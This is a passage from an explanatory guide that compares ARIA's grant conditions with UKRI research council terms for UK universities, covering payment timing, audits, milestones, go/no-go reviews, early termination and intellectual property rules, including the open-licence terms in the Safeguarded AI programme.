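If the university spends the £1 million evenly over a two-year project, it spends £125,000 a quarter, and it receives nothing during the first quarter. If it claims on the last permitted day and ARIA approves the claim at once, the money arrives about 37 days into the second quarter. By then the university has spent another £50,000, so its unreimbursed spending is about £175,000 just before the payment. The payment reduces this to £50,000, and it rises again to £175,000 before the next one. If ARIA takes the full 14 days to approve each claim,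 the peak is about £195,000.

The university's unreimbursed costs also reach £175,000 under version 1.6, though the timetable is different. The university has to claim by the fifth working day, and ARIA pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Version 1.6 sets no deadline for approval, so a long query about one invoice could leave the university with much higher unreimbursed costs.

Universities can ask for monthly payments, and ARIA sometimes agrees. In this example, monthly payments would reduce the peak to about £92,000. A university that leads a group of partners has more reason to ask, because version 1.7 requires it to pay its subcontractors' valid invoices within 30 days, even if ARIA has not yet paid. It must also submit complete claims on time, because ARIA reserves the right not to pay late or incomplete ones.

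The councils instead pay on a schedule that UKRI issues when a university accepts a grant. At the end of the grant, UKRI compares the total it has paid with what the university actually spent. UKRI can change the schedule after giving notice, and warns that a change may affect the overall value of the grant.

UKRI's standard terms do not give payment dates, so the table is based on the assumption that the council pays £100,000 at the end of each quarter and ARIA pays 37 days into the next quarter.

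| Point in the project | University's own money in an ARIA project | University's own money in a council project |
|---|---|---|
| End of first quarter | £125,000 | £25,000 |
| End of first year | £125,000 | £100,000 |
| End of second year | £125,000 | £200,000 |
| After the final payment | £0 | £200,000 |

The council grant strains the university's cash less than the ARIA contract in the first year, but more in the second. At an interest rate of 5%, ARIA's delays would cost the university about £11,000 over the two years, because it could have used the money elsewhere. ARIA does not repay loan interest. The cost is small compared with the extra £200,000, though a university that is close to running out of cash may care more about the £175,000 peak than about the total.

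### Receipts, timesheets and audits

With each claim, the university must send ARIA evidence for every item that cost more than £100. A train ticket to a conference could easily cost more than that, so a group that travels often will have many receipts to submit. ARIA also wants evidence of salary costs.

The councils do not normally ask for receipts. The university sends UKRI an expenditure statement within three months of the end of the grant, and UKRI can inspect the records behind it. If the statement is late, UKRI recovers 20% of the expenditure on the grant. If it is still missing six months after the grant ends, UKRI recovers everything it has paid, although the university can appeal.

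UKRI's most burdensome rule is probably its timesheet requirement. Anyone whose salary the university charges as a directly incurred cost must fill in timesheets if they also work on something else. They must record all their hours on every activity and account for time off such as annual leave, and a line manager must approve each timesheet within two months. Academics who lead projects can usually avoid this, because the university can charge their time as an estimate. ARIA's grant conditions do not mention timesheets, but ARIA pays salaries at actual cost, so a university would need some other way to show how much time a researcher with other work spent on the project.

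ARIA has given universities conflicting instructions about audits. In July 2026, ARIA told applicants on its website that grant holders must submit a report from a registered external auditor. Version 1.6 has a similar rule, but under Southern Cross's version 1.7 grant, which is above £500,000, a certificate from a qualified auditor or accountant "within your organisation" is enough.

The wording of a university's own grant applies once it has signed. ARIA's website answers are not part of the agreement, and ARIA can change the agreement only in writing, with both parties' signatures. A university with the same clause as Southern Cross can therefore use its own accountant, although ARIA may still carry out its own audit at any time up to seven years after the funding ends.

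A university negotiating a grant now should expect ARIA to want an external auditor, because the website answers are more recent than the Southern Cross grant. It can include the auditor's fee in its budget. The auditor will need access to the partners' accounts, since the lead university is responsible for the whole claim. If the draft agreement still allows an internal accountant, the university should ask ARIA to confirm in writing that this is enough.

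The councils require less auditing of individual grants. A university must provide an independently examined statement of account only if UKRI requests one. UKRI relies more on periodic reviews of how each university manages its grants.

### Inflation and changes of plan

Neither funder promises to cover all inflation in a project's costs. UKRI builds an allowance into its grants based on the GDP deflator, which measures price changes across the whole economy. If university pay rises faster than the allowance, the university pays the difference. ARIA repays actual costs, including any pay rises, but only up to the maximum in the grant. It tells applicants to start from the Bank of England's inflation forecast and adjust it for risks in their sector. An ARIA applicant can therefore budget for an expected pay settlement, but risks a shortfall if the settlement is higher.

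The councils are more generous than ARIA when staff take leave. If a researcher on the project goes on parental or long-term sick leave and the grant cannot cover the extra cost, UKRI will reimburse the university at the end of the grant, even if this takes the total above the original limit. This applies to directly incurred staff, for the time they are contracted to work on the grant. ARIA's grant conditions contain no similar promise.

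Council grants also give researchers clearer permission to change their spending. A group that saves money on travel can spend it on a researcher's salary without asking UKRI, because both are directly incurred costs. It cannot move money into or out of equipment in this way, or spend its overheads on something else. ARIA's grant has no rule on moving money between headings. But the university needs ARIA's agreement to change the project and must report its use of the grant each quarter, so a cautious finance office would probably ask ARIA about any large transfer.

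ARIA will not normally pay for anything the university buys or commits to before both parties have signed and the project has officially begun. UKRI accepts costs from the date it issues the grant agreement, if that is before the project's start date. A group with a council grant could therefore begin recruiting sooner without the university risking its own money.

### Doctoral students

ARIA can pay the stipends and tuition fees of doctoral students, including those from abroad. Applicants must say in their initial proposal whether they want to include students. ARIA then decides whether to pay for any part of the doctorate that falls outside the project, and may agree to do so if the project covers most of the doctorate. For example, a 30-month project under TA1.3 would cover well over half of a four-year doctorate, so the university could reasonably ask ARIA to pay for the final 18 months.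 If ARIA agrees to fund the whole doctorate, it will keep paying even if it ends the project early.

The councils generally pay for doctoral students through separate training grants. Under UKRI's standard terms, a university must not charge student costs to a research grant, though it can pay students for casual work. But the same terms and UKRI's guidance also describe "associated studentships" on research grants, for which UKRI pays 100% of the standard stipend and fees. Most likely, the ban is the general rule and some schemes make an exception. An academic who wants a student on a council grant should check whether the call allows it.

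This is an advantage of ARIA's funding for theoretical groups, where doctoral students do much of the research. It also carries some risk for the students, whose theses would depend on projects that ARIA can redirect.

### Who gains from full funding

Most of the benefit of ARIA's higher rate goes to the university's finances. The £1 million project has the same researchers and travel budget whoever funds it, but with ARIA's money the university does not have to find £200,000 elsewhere. The research group has no more to spend unless the university passes on some of the saving.

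The group can still benefit indirectly. Its university has less reason to discourage a bid that will not lose money, and nobody has to cover the 20% before work can start. This probably matters most for large projects and for universities with little money to spare. But the group or its administrators will have to collect the receipts, and they may get less help with equipment.

A group at a richer university might prefer the councils' rate, because a council's money supports a larger team than the same amount from ARIA when the university is willing to pay its share. ARIA can fund £1 million of research with £1 million, while a council can support a project costing £1.25 million because the university adds £250,000. The same is true of calls that set a limit on FEC. Under the £602,500 limit in UKRI's explainable AI call, for example, UKRI would normally pay £482,000 and the university would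 cover the rest.

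## Milestones, reviews and early termination

ARIA can end a university's grant at any time with 60 days' notice, and it reviews every project each quarter to decide whether anything should change. UKRI can also end a grant without giving a reason, but its standard terms include no scheduled points at which it decides whether the research continues.

ARIA checks that the work took place during the funding period before it reimburses a claim, but doesn't check whether the work succeeded. If the proof-checking group promises to support one proof format by month 9 and misses the date, the university can still claim that quarter's salaries. However, ARIA can cut the remaining funding or end the grant at the next review because of the delay.

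### Agreeing the milestones

Applicants and the programme team negotiate the milestones, which go into a table in the grant. In its notes on filling in the version 1.6 template, ARIA recommends leaving the recipient "scope for operational flexibility" and using the outputs only to check whether a task has been done. Larger projects can have as many milestones as they need, while opportunity seeds have two or three.

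These notes should help theoretical groups. A mathematician cannot honestly promise to prove a theorem by March, but can promise a written account of the approaches tried so far and a choice of which one to pursue. Similarly, the first milestone in ARIA's grant to Southern Cross University requires the university to have built its first spray nozzles and begun testing two technologies by month 6, but does not require the tests to succeed. However, meeting such milestones is weak evidence of progress. If ARIA later doubts the project, a university that has only delivered reports on time will have less evidence to offer than one with working software.

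A team can also miss a milestone because another team delivers late. Two of Southern Cross's later milestones depend on the University of Cambridge, which is developing nozzles under a separate ARIA grant. The milestone table notes the dependency, but neither the table nor the conditions cover what happens if Cambridge is late. TA1.2 teams had a similar problem, because they were to build software for a mathematical language that TA1.1 researchers were still designing. A university in this position could ask ARIA to count a milestone's deadline from the other team's delivery, instead of fixing a date.

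### Quarterly reviews

Each quarter, the researchers report online whether each milestone is on track, delayed, completed or changed. They also describe what they have learned, their priorities for the next quarter, and any difficulties or changes to the team. Under version 1.6 of the template, most of this description is optional for projects costing £500,000 or less. The programme team then meets the researchers and sends them written feedback.

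Both sides also rate the project red, amber or green. The researchers rate technical progress and delivery separately, and the programme team rates the project as a whole. On its website, ARIA defines green as exceptional progress with high confidence of success. Amber means credible progress, with known uncertainties and plans for handling them. Red means the project has serious problems, needs substantial changes, and may fail to reach either its goals or a useful new direction.

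ARIA expects many projects to be rated amber for much of their life and does not regard this as a criticism. This is worth explaining to a new team, because academics who have worked with companies may be used to treating amber as a warning. The grant conditions attach no consequences to any colour, but a university that receives a red rating should assume that ARIA is considering stronger action.

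ARIA estimates that reporting takes two to four hours a quarter, plus an hour for the meeting. Over the nine quarters of a TA1.2 project, this comes to 27 to 45 hours. There is also an hour-long interview each year about the project's wider effects, and a short questionnaire at the end.

This is a light burden if the estimate is right, but the estimate may leave out a good deal of work. ARIA does not make clear whether it includes time spent collecting receipts and preparing claims. In the call for TA1.2 and TA1.3, ARIA also planned longer reports on a few important milestones, and workshops about once a quarter for teams from different parts of the programme. Its staff can also visit the university, on dates both sides agree, to assess progress and identify new intellectual property.

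The programme director remains influential throughout. ARIA's grant to Southern Cross names the director, Mark Symes, as its "Grant Manager", the university's day-to-day contact. If the university disputes a decision, Symes and the university's representative, in this case the lead researcher, have up to 15 working days to resolve it. Symes therefore hears the complaint first, even if it is about his own judgement. If they can't resolve it, the dispute goes to a formal meeting between more senior contacts, including ARIA's chief product officer.

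ARIA's rules require it to consult outside experts before it funds a project, but the grant conditions do not require this before it ends one.

### What ARIA can do after a review

Clause 6 of the Standard Grant gives ARIA five options after a review. ARIA can let the project continue as planned, raise or cut the remaining funding, redefine the milestones, require remedial work, or end the grant. It must take into account anything the university tells it during the review.

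ARIA's power to increase a project's funding is valuable, and council grants have no real equivalent. ARIA told TA1.2 applicants that successful teams might expand their work after the first year. A team that made unexpectedly good progress on proof-checking, for example, could hire another programmer without entering a new competition.

ARIA can redefine milestones only with the university's agreement, which the university cannot unreasonably withhold. If ARIA asked the proof-checking group to support a different format because the TA1.1 researchers preferred it, the university would struggle to justify a refusal. It would have a better case for refusing if ARIA asked for a user interface that nobody in the group knew how to design.

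The rules on recording these decisions differ between versions of the agreement. Under version 1.6, both parties sign a written variation for any change that follows a review. In Southern Cross's version 1.7 grant, the equivalent clause covers decisions to continue, redefine milestones and require remedial work, but no longer covers decisions to raise or cut the funding.

ARIA might argue from this that it can now cut a grant without the university's signature. The university could reply by citing clauses 2.3 and 26. Under clause 2.3, changes to the amount of the grant are made with the university's agreement and recorded in a written variation. Under clause 26, a variation is valid only if both parties have signed it.

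The omission could also be a drafting error. Continuing "in line with existing plans" changes nothing, so it has no obvious need for a variation, and ARIA may have typed 6.2(a) where it meant 6.2(b), the power to change the funding. A university offered this wording should ask ARIA to clarify it before signing. Even if the university won the argument, its bargaining position would be weak, because ARIA could respond to a refusal by giving notice to end the whole grant.

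### Go/no-go milestones

A project continues after an ordinary review unless ARIA intervenes, but at a go/no-go milestone ARIA has to decide whether to continue it. Version 1.6 does not mention such milestones, whereas Southern Cross's version 1.7 grant leaves the decision to ARIA's sole discretion. If ARIA decides not to continue, it gives the usual 60 days' notice.

The new clause gives ARIA little extra legal power, since ARIA could already end a version 1.6 grant at any time, for any reason, with the same notice. Its main effect is probably on universities' expectations. A university that has met every measure in the table might otherwise feel entitled to continue, and the words "sole discretion" make that claim hard to defend.

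ARIA planned a go/no-go point for all TA1.2 and TA1.3 teams after 12 months, although it awarded funding for the whole project. It would judge TA1.2 teams on how well they had worked out, with the TA1.1 researchers, what the software had to do; they would not need finished software. TA1.3 teams would need to have identified, designed and tested a small set of interfaces. ARIA said it would look for a viable way forward, change a project's direction where necessary, and close the project only if it found none.

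A competent team could therefore expect to pass, but some of the risk was outside its control. If the TA1.1 researchers had not settled on a theory by month 12, the TA1.2 teams would have had trouble specifying software for it. ARIA also reserved the right to judge projects against additional agreed milestones as the programme's priorities changed, and they changed a great deal when ARIA cancelled TA2.

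Southern Cross's cloud-brightening grant shows how go/no-go points can work over a longer project. The researchers want to spray sea salt into clouds over the Great Barrier Reef to make them reflect more sunlight. The five-year plan has 12 milestones, four of which are go/no-go points. The table shows these four and the two ordinary milestones in the first year.

| Month | Subject | Go/no-go? | What ARIA expects |
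|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nozzles | No | First designs built and tests begun on two technologies |
| 12 | Public engagement | No | A strategy for involving local people and traditional owners, and evidence of work with them |
| 15 | Small outdoor experiments | Yes | Evidence of safety, legal compliance and effective consultation |
| 19 | Matched funding | Yes | Money or help in kind from other sources |
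| 36 | Choice of sprayer | Yes | A review of prototype tests before building several units |
| 36 | Large outdoor experiment | Yes | Further evidence on safety and consultation, for an area of up to 10 km by 10 km |

Only two of the four go/no-go decisions are about safety and public consent. The month-19 decision depends on whether the university can raise money, so the project could end even if the science went well. If the university raised only £5 million of the £10 million it needs, ARIA could release about £2 million of its own, provided the team had enough to reach the next go/no-go point. If the university raised the full amount, ARIA could still choose not to release its share.

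ARIA has committed funding only until 24 March 2027, 19 months after the start. If it decides then not to continue the project, the grant will expire, so ARIA will not need to give 60 days' notice or pay any of the costs that follow a termination. A TA1.2 team with a grant for all 27 months would be better protected. Universities should therefore check whether a go/no-go point falls during the funded period or at the end of it.

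The published plan also has a scheduling problem. ARIA places the month-15 decision in the second phase, which is supposed to begin only after a "go" at month 19. The parties can correct this later because everything after month 19 is indicative, but the inconsistency shows why researchers should read the milestone table as carefully as the legal conditions.

The plan includes a fallback that would be worth copying. If the new nozzle design is not ready by month 27, the team will go back to its existing equipment for further tests. A software group's milestones could similarly let it adapt an existing proof checker if its own is too slow. ARIA says it ends agreements on performance grounds when a team neither makes progress nor finds another way to contribute, so an agreed alternative could save a project.

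### How an ARIA grant can end

The university's position after a termination depends on the route ARIA takes. These are the main ones:

| Reason for ending the grant | Notice | Does ARIA promise to pay "unavoidable costs"? |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA decides to stop, including at a go/no-go point | 60 days | Yes |
| ARIA rejects the plan for replacing a key researcher | 30 days | No |
| The university defaults | None, after a chance to fix any fault that can be fixed | No |
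| The university decides to stop | 60 days | No |

Defaults include material breaches of the agreement, misleading information in the application, failure to start within 30 days of the agreed date, and performance that does not improve after remedial work. A university should therefore be careful about what it promises in a remedial plan. If the plan fails, ARIA can end the grant immediately, without paying the costs it would owe if it gave 60 days' notice. ARIA must first specify the problem and, if it can be fixed, allow a reasonable time to fix it.

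ARIA and the university can also end part of a grant. For instance, ARIA could stop the proof-checking group's work on neural networks and keep the rest. It can ask for a written exit plan, which may involve handing the work to another organisation.

ARIA defines "unavoidable costs" narrowly, as money that the university has to pay to subcontractors or other third parties because it is ending subcontracts early. Subcontracts here include contracts for services and facilities that the project needs. If the proof-checking group had rented computing power for two years and had to pay £8,000 to cancel, it could probably claim that money, but it could not claim the salary of a researcher whose contract had another year to run.

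Even for subcontracts, the university must show that the costs were reasonable, that it tried to reduce them and that it would not have incurred them if the grant had continued. It must also ensure that any subcontract worth more than £250,000 ends automatically when the grant does. This protects ARIA and the lead university from large cancellation charges but passes the risk to partners. A partner university with a £300,000 subcontract would lose its funding on the same day as the lead university.

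ARIA can ask at any time for an estimate of its liability for these costs. A university approaching a go/no-go point would benefit from preparing the estimate anyway, along with a list of the staff costs that ARIA would not cover.

Under a separate clause, ARIA will not pay the costs of ending someone's employment unless the university hired them for the project, the grant funding letter specifies them, and the costs are normal statutory or contractual ones. Even then, ARIA does not quite promise to pay, because the clause only makes an exception to a refusal. But a university could reasonably argue that ARIA would not have included the exception unless it meant to pay.

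### A postdoctoral researcher at month 12

Suppose the proof-checking group wins a 27-month TA1.2 grant and needs a postdoctoral researcher. ARIA expected some TA1.2 and TA1.3 teams to recruit after their projects began. Recruitment takes three months, and the university offers the successful candidate a contract for the remaining 24 months.

At month 12, when the postdoc has been in the job for nine months, ARIA decides not to continue and gives notice the same day. The grant stays in force for 60 days, so the university can still claim the postdoc's salary until about month 14. The postdoc then has 13 months left on the contract without project funding.

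The university employs the postdoc, so it now has to deal with the problem. If this costs £5,000 a month, keeping them for the rest of the contract would cost £65,000. The university might find them a place on another grant, but few projects need a specialist in formal proof at two months' notice.

It could also make the postdoc redundant, if the contract allows this. With a three-month notice period, the university would pay for about one month after the grant ended (£5,000) if it gave notice on the day ARIA did, or for all three months (£15,000) if it waited until the funding stopped. Any redundancy pay would be extra. Earlier notice would give the postdoc less time to find another job.

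ARIA would probably not cover the postdoc's redundancy costs. The university hired the postdoc for the project, but only after signing the grant, so the funding letter is unlikely to specify them. The university could ask ARIA to add the postdoc to the list of key researchers, which might count as specifying them. But ARIA can end a grant if a key researcher leaves and it does not accept the replacement. Postdocs change jobs often, so naming one could make the whole project less secure. It would be safer to ask for a special clause that covers redundancy costs for project staff without making them key researchers.

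A cautious university might instead offer a contract that runs only to month 14, with an extension if ARIA approves. This moves most of the university's risk to the postdoc, who would be taking an 11-month job. Good candidates with other offers might well refuse, and a team that cannot recruit is more likely to fail at month 12. In my view the full contract is usually the better choice for a university that can afford it.

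Time spent recruiting also comes out of the 12 months. An ARIA project must begin within 30 days of its start date unless ARIA agrees to a delay. A council grant can start up to six months late without being shortened, so a university has time to recruit first.

### Doctoral students and departing researchers

A doctoral student on the same project could be better off than the postdoc, because ARIA has promised to keep funding some doctorates after it ends a project. The student and supervisor would have to adjust the thesis, perhaps by switching from testing the group's proof checker to studying the theory behind it.

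But ARIA makes this promise on its website, and neither the version 1.6 template nor Southern Cross's grant includes it. Under the grant, eligible costs are payments the university makes during the funding period, so they would not include a stipend paid two years after a termination. A university should ask ARIA to write the promise into the funding letter, which has a paragraph for agreed amendments.

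Projects can also end because someone leaves. If the lead researcher or another key researcher moves or can no longer take part, the university must tell ARIA promptly. The university then has 60 days to nominate a successor or agree to transfer the grant to another organisation. ARIA must approve either arrangement, and can end the grant with 30 days' notice if it does not.

The risk grows with the number of key researchers a grant lists. Southern Cross's grant lists six, at five organisations in Australia and Germany. If the head of cloud modelling in Berlin took another job, Southern Cross would have to find a replacement who satisfied ARIA, even though its own staff had not changed. Universities therefore have a good reason to list only the people the project cannot do without.

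The councils must also approve a new project leader, but they leave other staffing decisions to the university. UKRI says in its guidance on grant terms that it wants to know the new leader is eligible and has the expertise to finish the project. A grant can move with its leader if both universities agree and UKRI approves, though this takes at least four months and brings no extra money. If the universities cannot make suitable arrangements, UKRI will consider ending the grant. A fellowship supports a named person, so it ends automatically if that person resigns.

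### Monitoring and changing a council grant

Academics with council grants have much less contact with their funder. UKRI's *Standard terms and conditions of grant* requires them to record publications and other outcomes in an online system during the grant and for some years afterwards. If they do not, UKRI suspends payments and refuses to consider new proposals that they lead or co-lead. UKRI can also ask for progress updates or visit the team, but it requires a final report only in exceptional cases.

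The standard terms do not require quarterly reviews, colour ratings or go/no-go points, although a council can add special conditions to an individual award. A researcher whose first idea fails can therefore usually try another without defending the change to a programme director. But nobody at the council is likely to notice a struggling project early or offer more money to a successful one.

Researchers can also change their methods more freely with a research council grant. They must consult UKRI about major changes, such as adding or removing a work package or changing the fundamental research question. UKRI may then ask for a revised proposal, and can revise or end the grant. But if the proof-checking group only wanted to replace one algorithm with another, it could do so without consulting UKRI. With an ARIA grant, the group would need written agreement for any change to the project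 activities, so it would be sensible to describe them in fairly general terms at the start.

ARIA may be more flexible about time. Its grant conditions allow extensions of any length if both parties sign, though the university has no right to one. The councils can extend a grant without adding money, but the length depends on the cause. For reasons to do with people, such as sick leave, parental leave or bereavement, the extension can be as long as the delay. Extensions for other reasons are normally limited to a total of six months over the life of the grant.

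UKRI counts slow recruitment and visa delays as "non-people" reasons, so a group that took seven months to hire its postdoc could not normally recover all the lost time. It makes exceptions for some problems, including natural disasters and long delays at large research facilities. It does not normally give extensions to write more papers or to keep someone employed until their next grant begins, and it does not allow time for contingencies.

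UKRI reserves the right to amend its standard terms at any time, and the latest version normally applies to every grant immediately. The six-month limit, for example, applies to existing grants as well as new ones, although extensions that UKRI approved before 1 April 2026 do not count towards it. The university must normally cover the cost of any change from the existing grant.

UKRI often uses its power to change the terms of existing grants. A university that began a three-year grant on 5 April 2023, when version 11 of the terms took effect, would have worked under six versions by the end. Many of the changes were about security, policies and record-keeping, so most researchers may not have noticed them. ARIA cannot impose new terms on a university that has already signed. An ARIA grant gives a university more stable legal terms, though funding for the research is less secure.

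UKRI can also change the value of a grant to reflect inflation, or because of government decisions that affect UKRI's own funding. So a council-funded group could lose money for reasons unrelated to its performance.

### Ending a council grant

UKRI's legal power to end a grant is about as wide as ARIA's. UKRI can end a grant at any time with "reasonable notice", which it does not define, so the university might get more or less than ARIA's 60 days. The standard terms do not give the university the same right to end the grant by giving notice.

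UKRI may pay for "outstanding and unavoidable commitments", a broader phrase than ARIA's definition, but only as far as it agrees the payment is necessary. It accepts no liability for redundancy, and explains in its guidance that universities cannot charge redundancy costs to a grant because indirect costs already cover them. The same reasoning presumably applies to an ARIA grant with overheads based on TRAC.

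Early termination also reduces the overheads that UKRI pays. If a grant ends more than six months early, the university receives only a proportionate share of its directly allocated and indirect costs. If it ends within the last six months, UKRI pays the full amount for buildings and central services but still reduces its payment for the lead researcher's time.

On paper, then, a postdoc on a council grant has little more protection than one on an ARIA grant, and would have less if UKRI considered a month's notice reasonable. The terms do not show how often either funder uses these powers. But ARIA has to make a decision at each go/no-go point, and its staff examine the project every quarter, whereas a council does not routinely review the project and would have to choose to intervene. A council grant is therefore probably much less likely to be terminated early for poor progress. A head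 of department could reasonably offer a postdoc a contract for the full length of a council grant, but should set money aside before doing the same with an ARIA grant that has a go/no-go point at month 12.

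## Intellectual property, publication and spin-out companies

A university normally owns the results of its research, whether ARIA or a research council funds it. ARIA attaches many more conditions to that ownership, including a limit on how much of a spin-out company the university can take. It also required teams in TA1 of Safeguarded AI to let anyone use their results free of charge.

### Ownership and publication

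Under the Standard Grant, ARIA leaves all foreground IP with the university, unless the university's policy gives it to individual researchers. Universities usually license inventions through a technology transfer office, which may be a separate company. If the IP passes to that company, a researcher or anyone else, the university has to bind the new owner to ARIA's conditions. The conditions continue after the funding ends and have no expiry date.

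ARIA takes few rights for itself. It can ask for details of all the results and can copy reports and agreed outputs to help plan its programmes, but it must keep them confidential. Background IP stays with its existing owner. The university must tell ARIA only if the project, or a later product, needs more background IP than expected.

The university must notify ARIA before anyone publishes results from the project. ARIA asks for 30 days' notice where practicable, and at least 48 hours in every case. ARIA cannot use this clause to stop a paper. It wants the notice so that there is time to discuss a patent, because in the UK and most of Europe an inventor generally cannot patent an invention after publishing it.

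This should cause little trouble for a journal article, which takes months to appear. But computer scientists often finish conference papers on the day of the deadline, and some post them online straight away. The proof-checking group could avoid a rush by sending ARIA a summary of its main result a month earlier. Often there will be nothing to patent, because UK law does not allow patents on mathematical methods or computer programs as such.

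ARIA will cover reasonable patent costs that are relevant to the project, but only payments that the university makes during the funding period. A patent can need renewal fees for up to 20 years. A university that wants to abandon a patent must give ARIA at least 30 days' notice, so that ARIA can offer to pay for it or ask to take it over.

ARIA's standard conditions do not require the university to publish anything, but both sides have to agree the text of any press release about the grant. A university's press office should therefore contact ARIA before it announces an award.

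### Licences and foreign income

ARIA expects universities to exploit their results commercially where they can. If a university chooses not to, it can ask ARIA to do so instead, and ARIA may then request ownership of the IP. The university would keep a licence to use it for research.

Anyone who took an active part in the project and wants to exploit their own results must get a chance to negotiate for the rights, on reasonable terms, before the university negotiates with a company in which no participant has a stake. This could help a postdoc who wants to start a company around the proof checker when the university would rather license it to an established firm. But the negotiations can still fail, and ARIA has no rule for choosing between two inventors who want to start rival companies.

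The university must give government bodies the best price that any other customer gets. This duty also covers products its licensees sell, so the university needs to include it in its licences.

A university can license or sell results abroad without ARIA's permission, but ARIA charges a fee of 25% on top of whatever the university earns from a non-UK entity. If an American company owes the university £100, the university must arrange to collect £125 and pass £25 to ARIA. If the company refuses to pay more than £100 in total, the university would keep £80 and ARIA would receive £20, so the university may bear part of the fee.

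ARIA treats a company as British only if its ultimate parent has its headquarters and principal establishment in the UK. The London subsidiary of an American firm therefore counts as foreign, and a British start-up becomes foreign if it moves its headquarters to California to raise money. Under the same wording, an overseas university would owe the fee on all its income from the results, even income from a British licensee.

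One-off sales are harder to handle. Suppose a university sells its rights to a British company for £100,000, and the company moves abroad three years later. The main clause applies the fee to money the university receives while the buyer is foreign, so nothing further should be due. But ARIA warns in a note to its model licence clause that a later move abroad could mean an additional payment. Before signing the sale, a university should settle who would make that payment.

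### Limits on equity and royalties

When a university licenses or sells foreground IP to a company, ARIA makes the university choose between shares and royalties. The university can take up to 10% of the company before outside investment, with no preferential right to buy more. Alternatively, it can charge a capped royalty, but no upfront fee, annual fee, milestone payment or minimum royalty. Any part of the university's stake that it transfers to an investment fund counts towards the 10%, but shares it buys for cash alongside other investors do not.

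The company owes no royalty until total net sales of products that use the IP exceed £50 million. Above that, the maximum rate depends on the product's profit margin. Suppose a company sells £80 million of a high-margin product based on the proof checker. The university receives up to 2% of the £30 million above the threshold, or up to £600,000. If the company is a non-UK entity, it owes a further 25% of the royalty, or up to £150,000, which the university passes to ARIA.

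| Total net sales | Low margin (0.5%) | Medium margin (1%) | High margin (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £80 million | £150,000 | £300,000 | £600,000 |
| £150 million | £500,000 | £1,000,000 | £2,000,000 |

The threshold applies to total sales over the life of the product. A company selling £10 million a year would pay nothing for five years, and then up to £200,000 a year. ARIA does not define the three margins, so the licence needs to define them.

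The university can also charge up to 10% of what the company earns by licensing the IP to others. ARIA describes the £50 million threshold as applying to sales of products and services, so the university could argue that no threshold applies to its share of licensing income.

For a university licensing to a start-up, shares will usually be a better choice than a royalty. If later investors end up with 40% of the company, the university's 10% shrinks to 6%, worth £3 million if someone buys the company for £50 million. The university would receive that money even if the company had sold very little. An established firm is unlikely to offer shares, so the university would have to accept the royalty. ARIA's limits cover licences to any third party, although they appear under the heading "Spin-outs".

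The university can take a larger stake or royalty in return for background IP, or for facilities and staff it provides separately from the project. If the company also relied on a program the university already owned, the university could ask for extra shares in proportion to that program's contribution. Founders may well disagree with the university about the proportion. The university must tell ARIA the overall stake or royalty before the deal completes, and ARIA forbids it from using artificial means to avoid the limits.

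UK universities set their own policies on spin-outs, and their stakes vary by field. In an independent review for the government in November 2023, Irene Tracey and Andrew Williamson favoured university stakes of 10% to 25% in the life sciences and 10% or less in fields such as software. The government accepted their recommendations. ARIA's limit is close to the recommended stake in a software company, but could more than halve a university's stake in a drug company. Some universities also take both shares and royalties from the same spin-out, which ARIA does not allow for foreground IP.

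### The open terms in TA1

ARIA warns applicants that it may change its usual approach to IP to suit a programme, and it did so for Safeguarded AI. In the call for TA1.2 and TA1.3, ARIA set three rules:

- Teams had to publish everything except software under a Creative Commons Attribution (CC-BY) licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the source.
- They had to release software under both the MIT licence and the Apache 2 licence.
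- If they patented anything, they had to make a "non-aggression pledge", a promise not to assert the patent against others.

ARIA had set the same rules for the mathematicians in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024).

Users of the software can choose either of the two licences. Both allow commercial use and let a company keep its own additions secret. ARIA wanted both because some other open-source licences are compatible with only one of them. The Linux operating system kernel, for example, uses a licence whose terms conflict with Apache 2 but not with MIT. A developer who wanted to put the proof checker into the kernel could therefore use it under the MIT licence.

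The patent pledge covers patent rights that some of these licences leave out. Apache 2 gives users permission under the contributors' patents, but MIT does not mention patents and CC-BY excludes them. Without the pledge, a university could publish a method under CC-BY and still sue a company for using it. ARIA linked to an example pledge but did not prescribe the wording. A university might want its pledge to lapse if a user sues it first.

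ARIA had two reasons for choosing open terms. First, it wanted ideas to move easily between teams, and it planned to survey TA1.1 researchers twice a year, partly on whether other teams were using their results. Second, it hoped the TA1 software would become a platform on which many parties could check whether AI systems complied with internationally agreed rules. A foreign government is more likely to trust a proof about a British AI system if it can inspect the proof checker and run it on its own computers.

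It would be safer for universities to put the open licences in the funding letter, which overrides the standard conditions. A funding call is not automatically part of the grant, and the standard conditions take precedence over the project description. If the open licences appear only in that description, the university could have a duty to seek commercial income from software it has promised to give away.

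For TA1.1, ARIA expected to use the agreement it normally reserves for enterprises doing basic research. ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Agreement* (2024) includes a separate schedule of terms that apply if anyone exploits the results commercially. A TA1.1 university therefore has the same reason to get the open terms into its letter.

The publication notice requirement also suits open-source work badly. "Results" include software, so on a literal reading, a team that adds code to a public website every day would have to warn ARIA at least 48 hours before each addition. These notices serve little purpose if the university has already promised not to assert its patents. The university could ask ARIA to accept a single notice for the whole project.

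### What the limits still affect once code is open

Once the proof checker is public, a start-up can use it without asking the university. The university has no exclusive rights to sell, so it has little basis for demanding shares or royalties in return for the code. ARIA's limits then matter only for other foreground IP that the company wants, such as a trade mark or the team's unwritten technical know-how. The university can still negotiate for shares in return for background IP or laboratory space, which ARIA's limits do not cover.

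The foreign fee also loses most of its effect, because it would be 25% of zero. A Californian company could build a very profitable product on the code, owe ARIA nothing, and charge the British government whatever it liked. Under the standard conditions, the university must ensure that government bodies get the best price for products using the results, but it cannot impose this on a third party that took the code under the MIT licence. This is another point to settle in the funding letter.

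The researchers could still start a company. If they write a faster version of the proof checker after the project ends, the new code is not foreground IP and ARIA does not require them to release it. They would not need to negotiate over the original code, which could save months. But competitors could use the original code too, so the researchers would have to attract investors and customers with their expertise and whatever they had added.

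### Different terms in the other calls

ARIA was less specific in TA1.4, where most of the work was in the social sciences and law. It required open-access results and open-source software, including documentation, but named no licence and asked for no patent pledge. A TA1.4 team could therefore have chosen an open-source licence that, unlike MIT and Apache 2, requires companies to share their improvements.

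For TA2, ARIA took almost the opposite approach, because the machine learning work might have produced dangerous capabilities. In *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), an early invitation to interested organisations, ARIA planned to have the work done in a secure environment. It would have allowed patents without a pledge, but expected to protect most patentable inventions as trade secrets. This would have suited academics poorly, since they usually need to publish to advance their careers.

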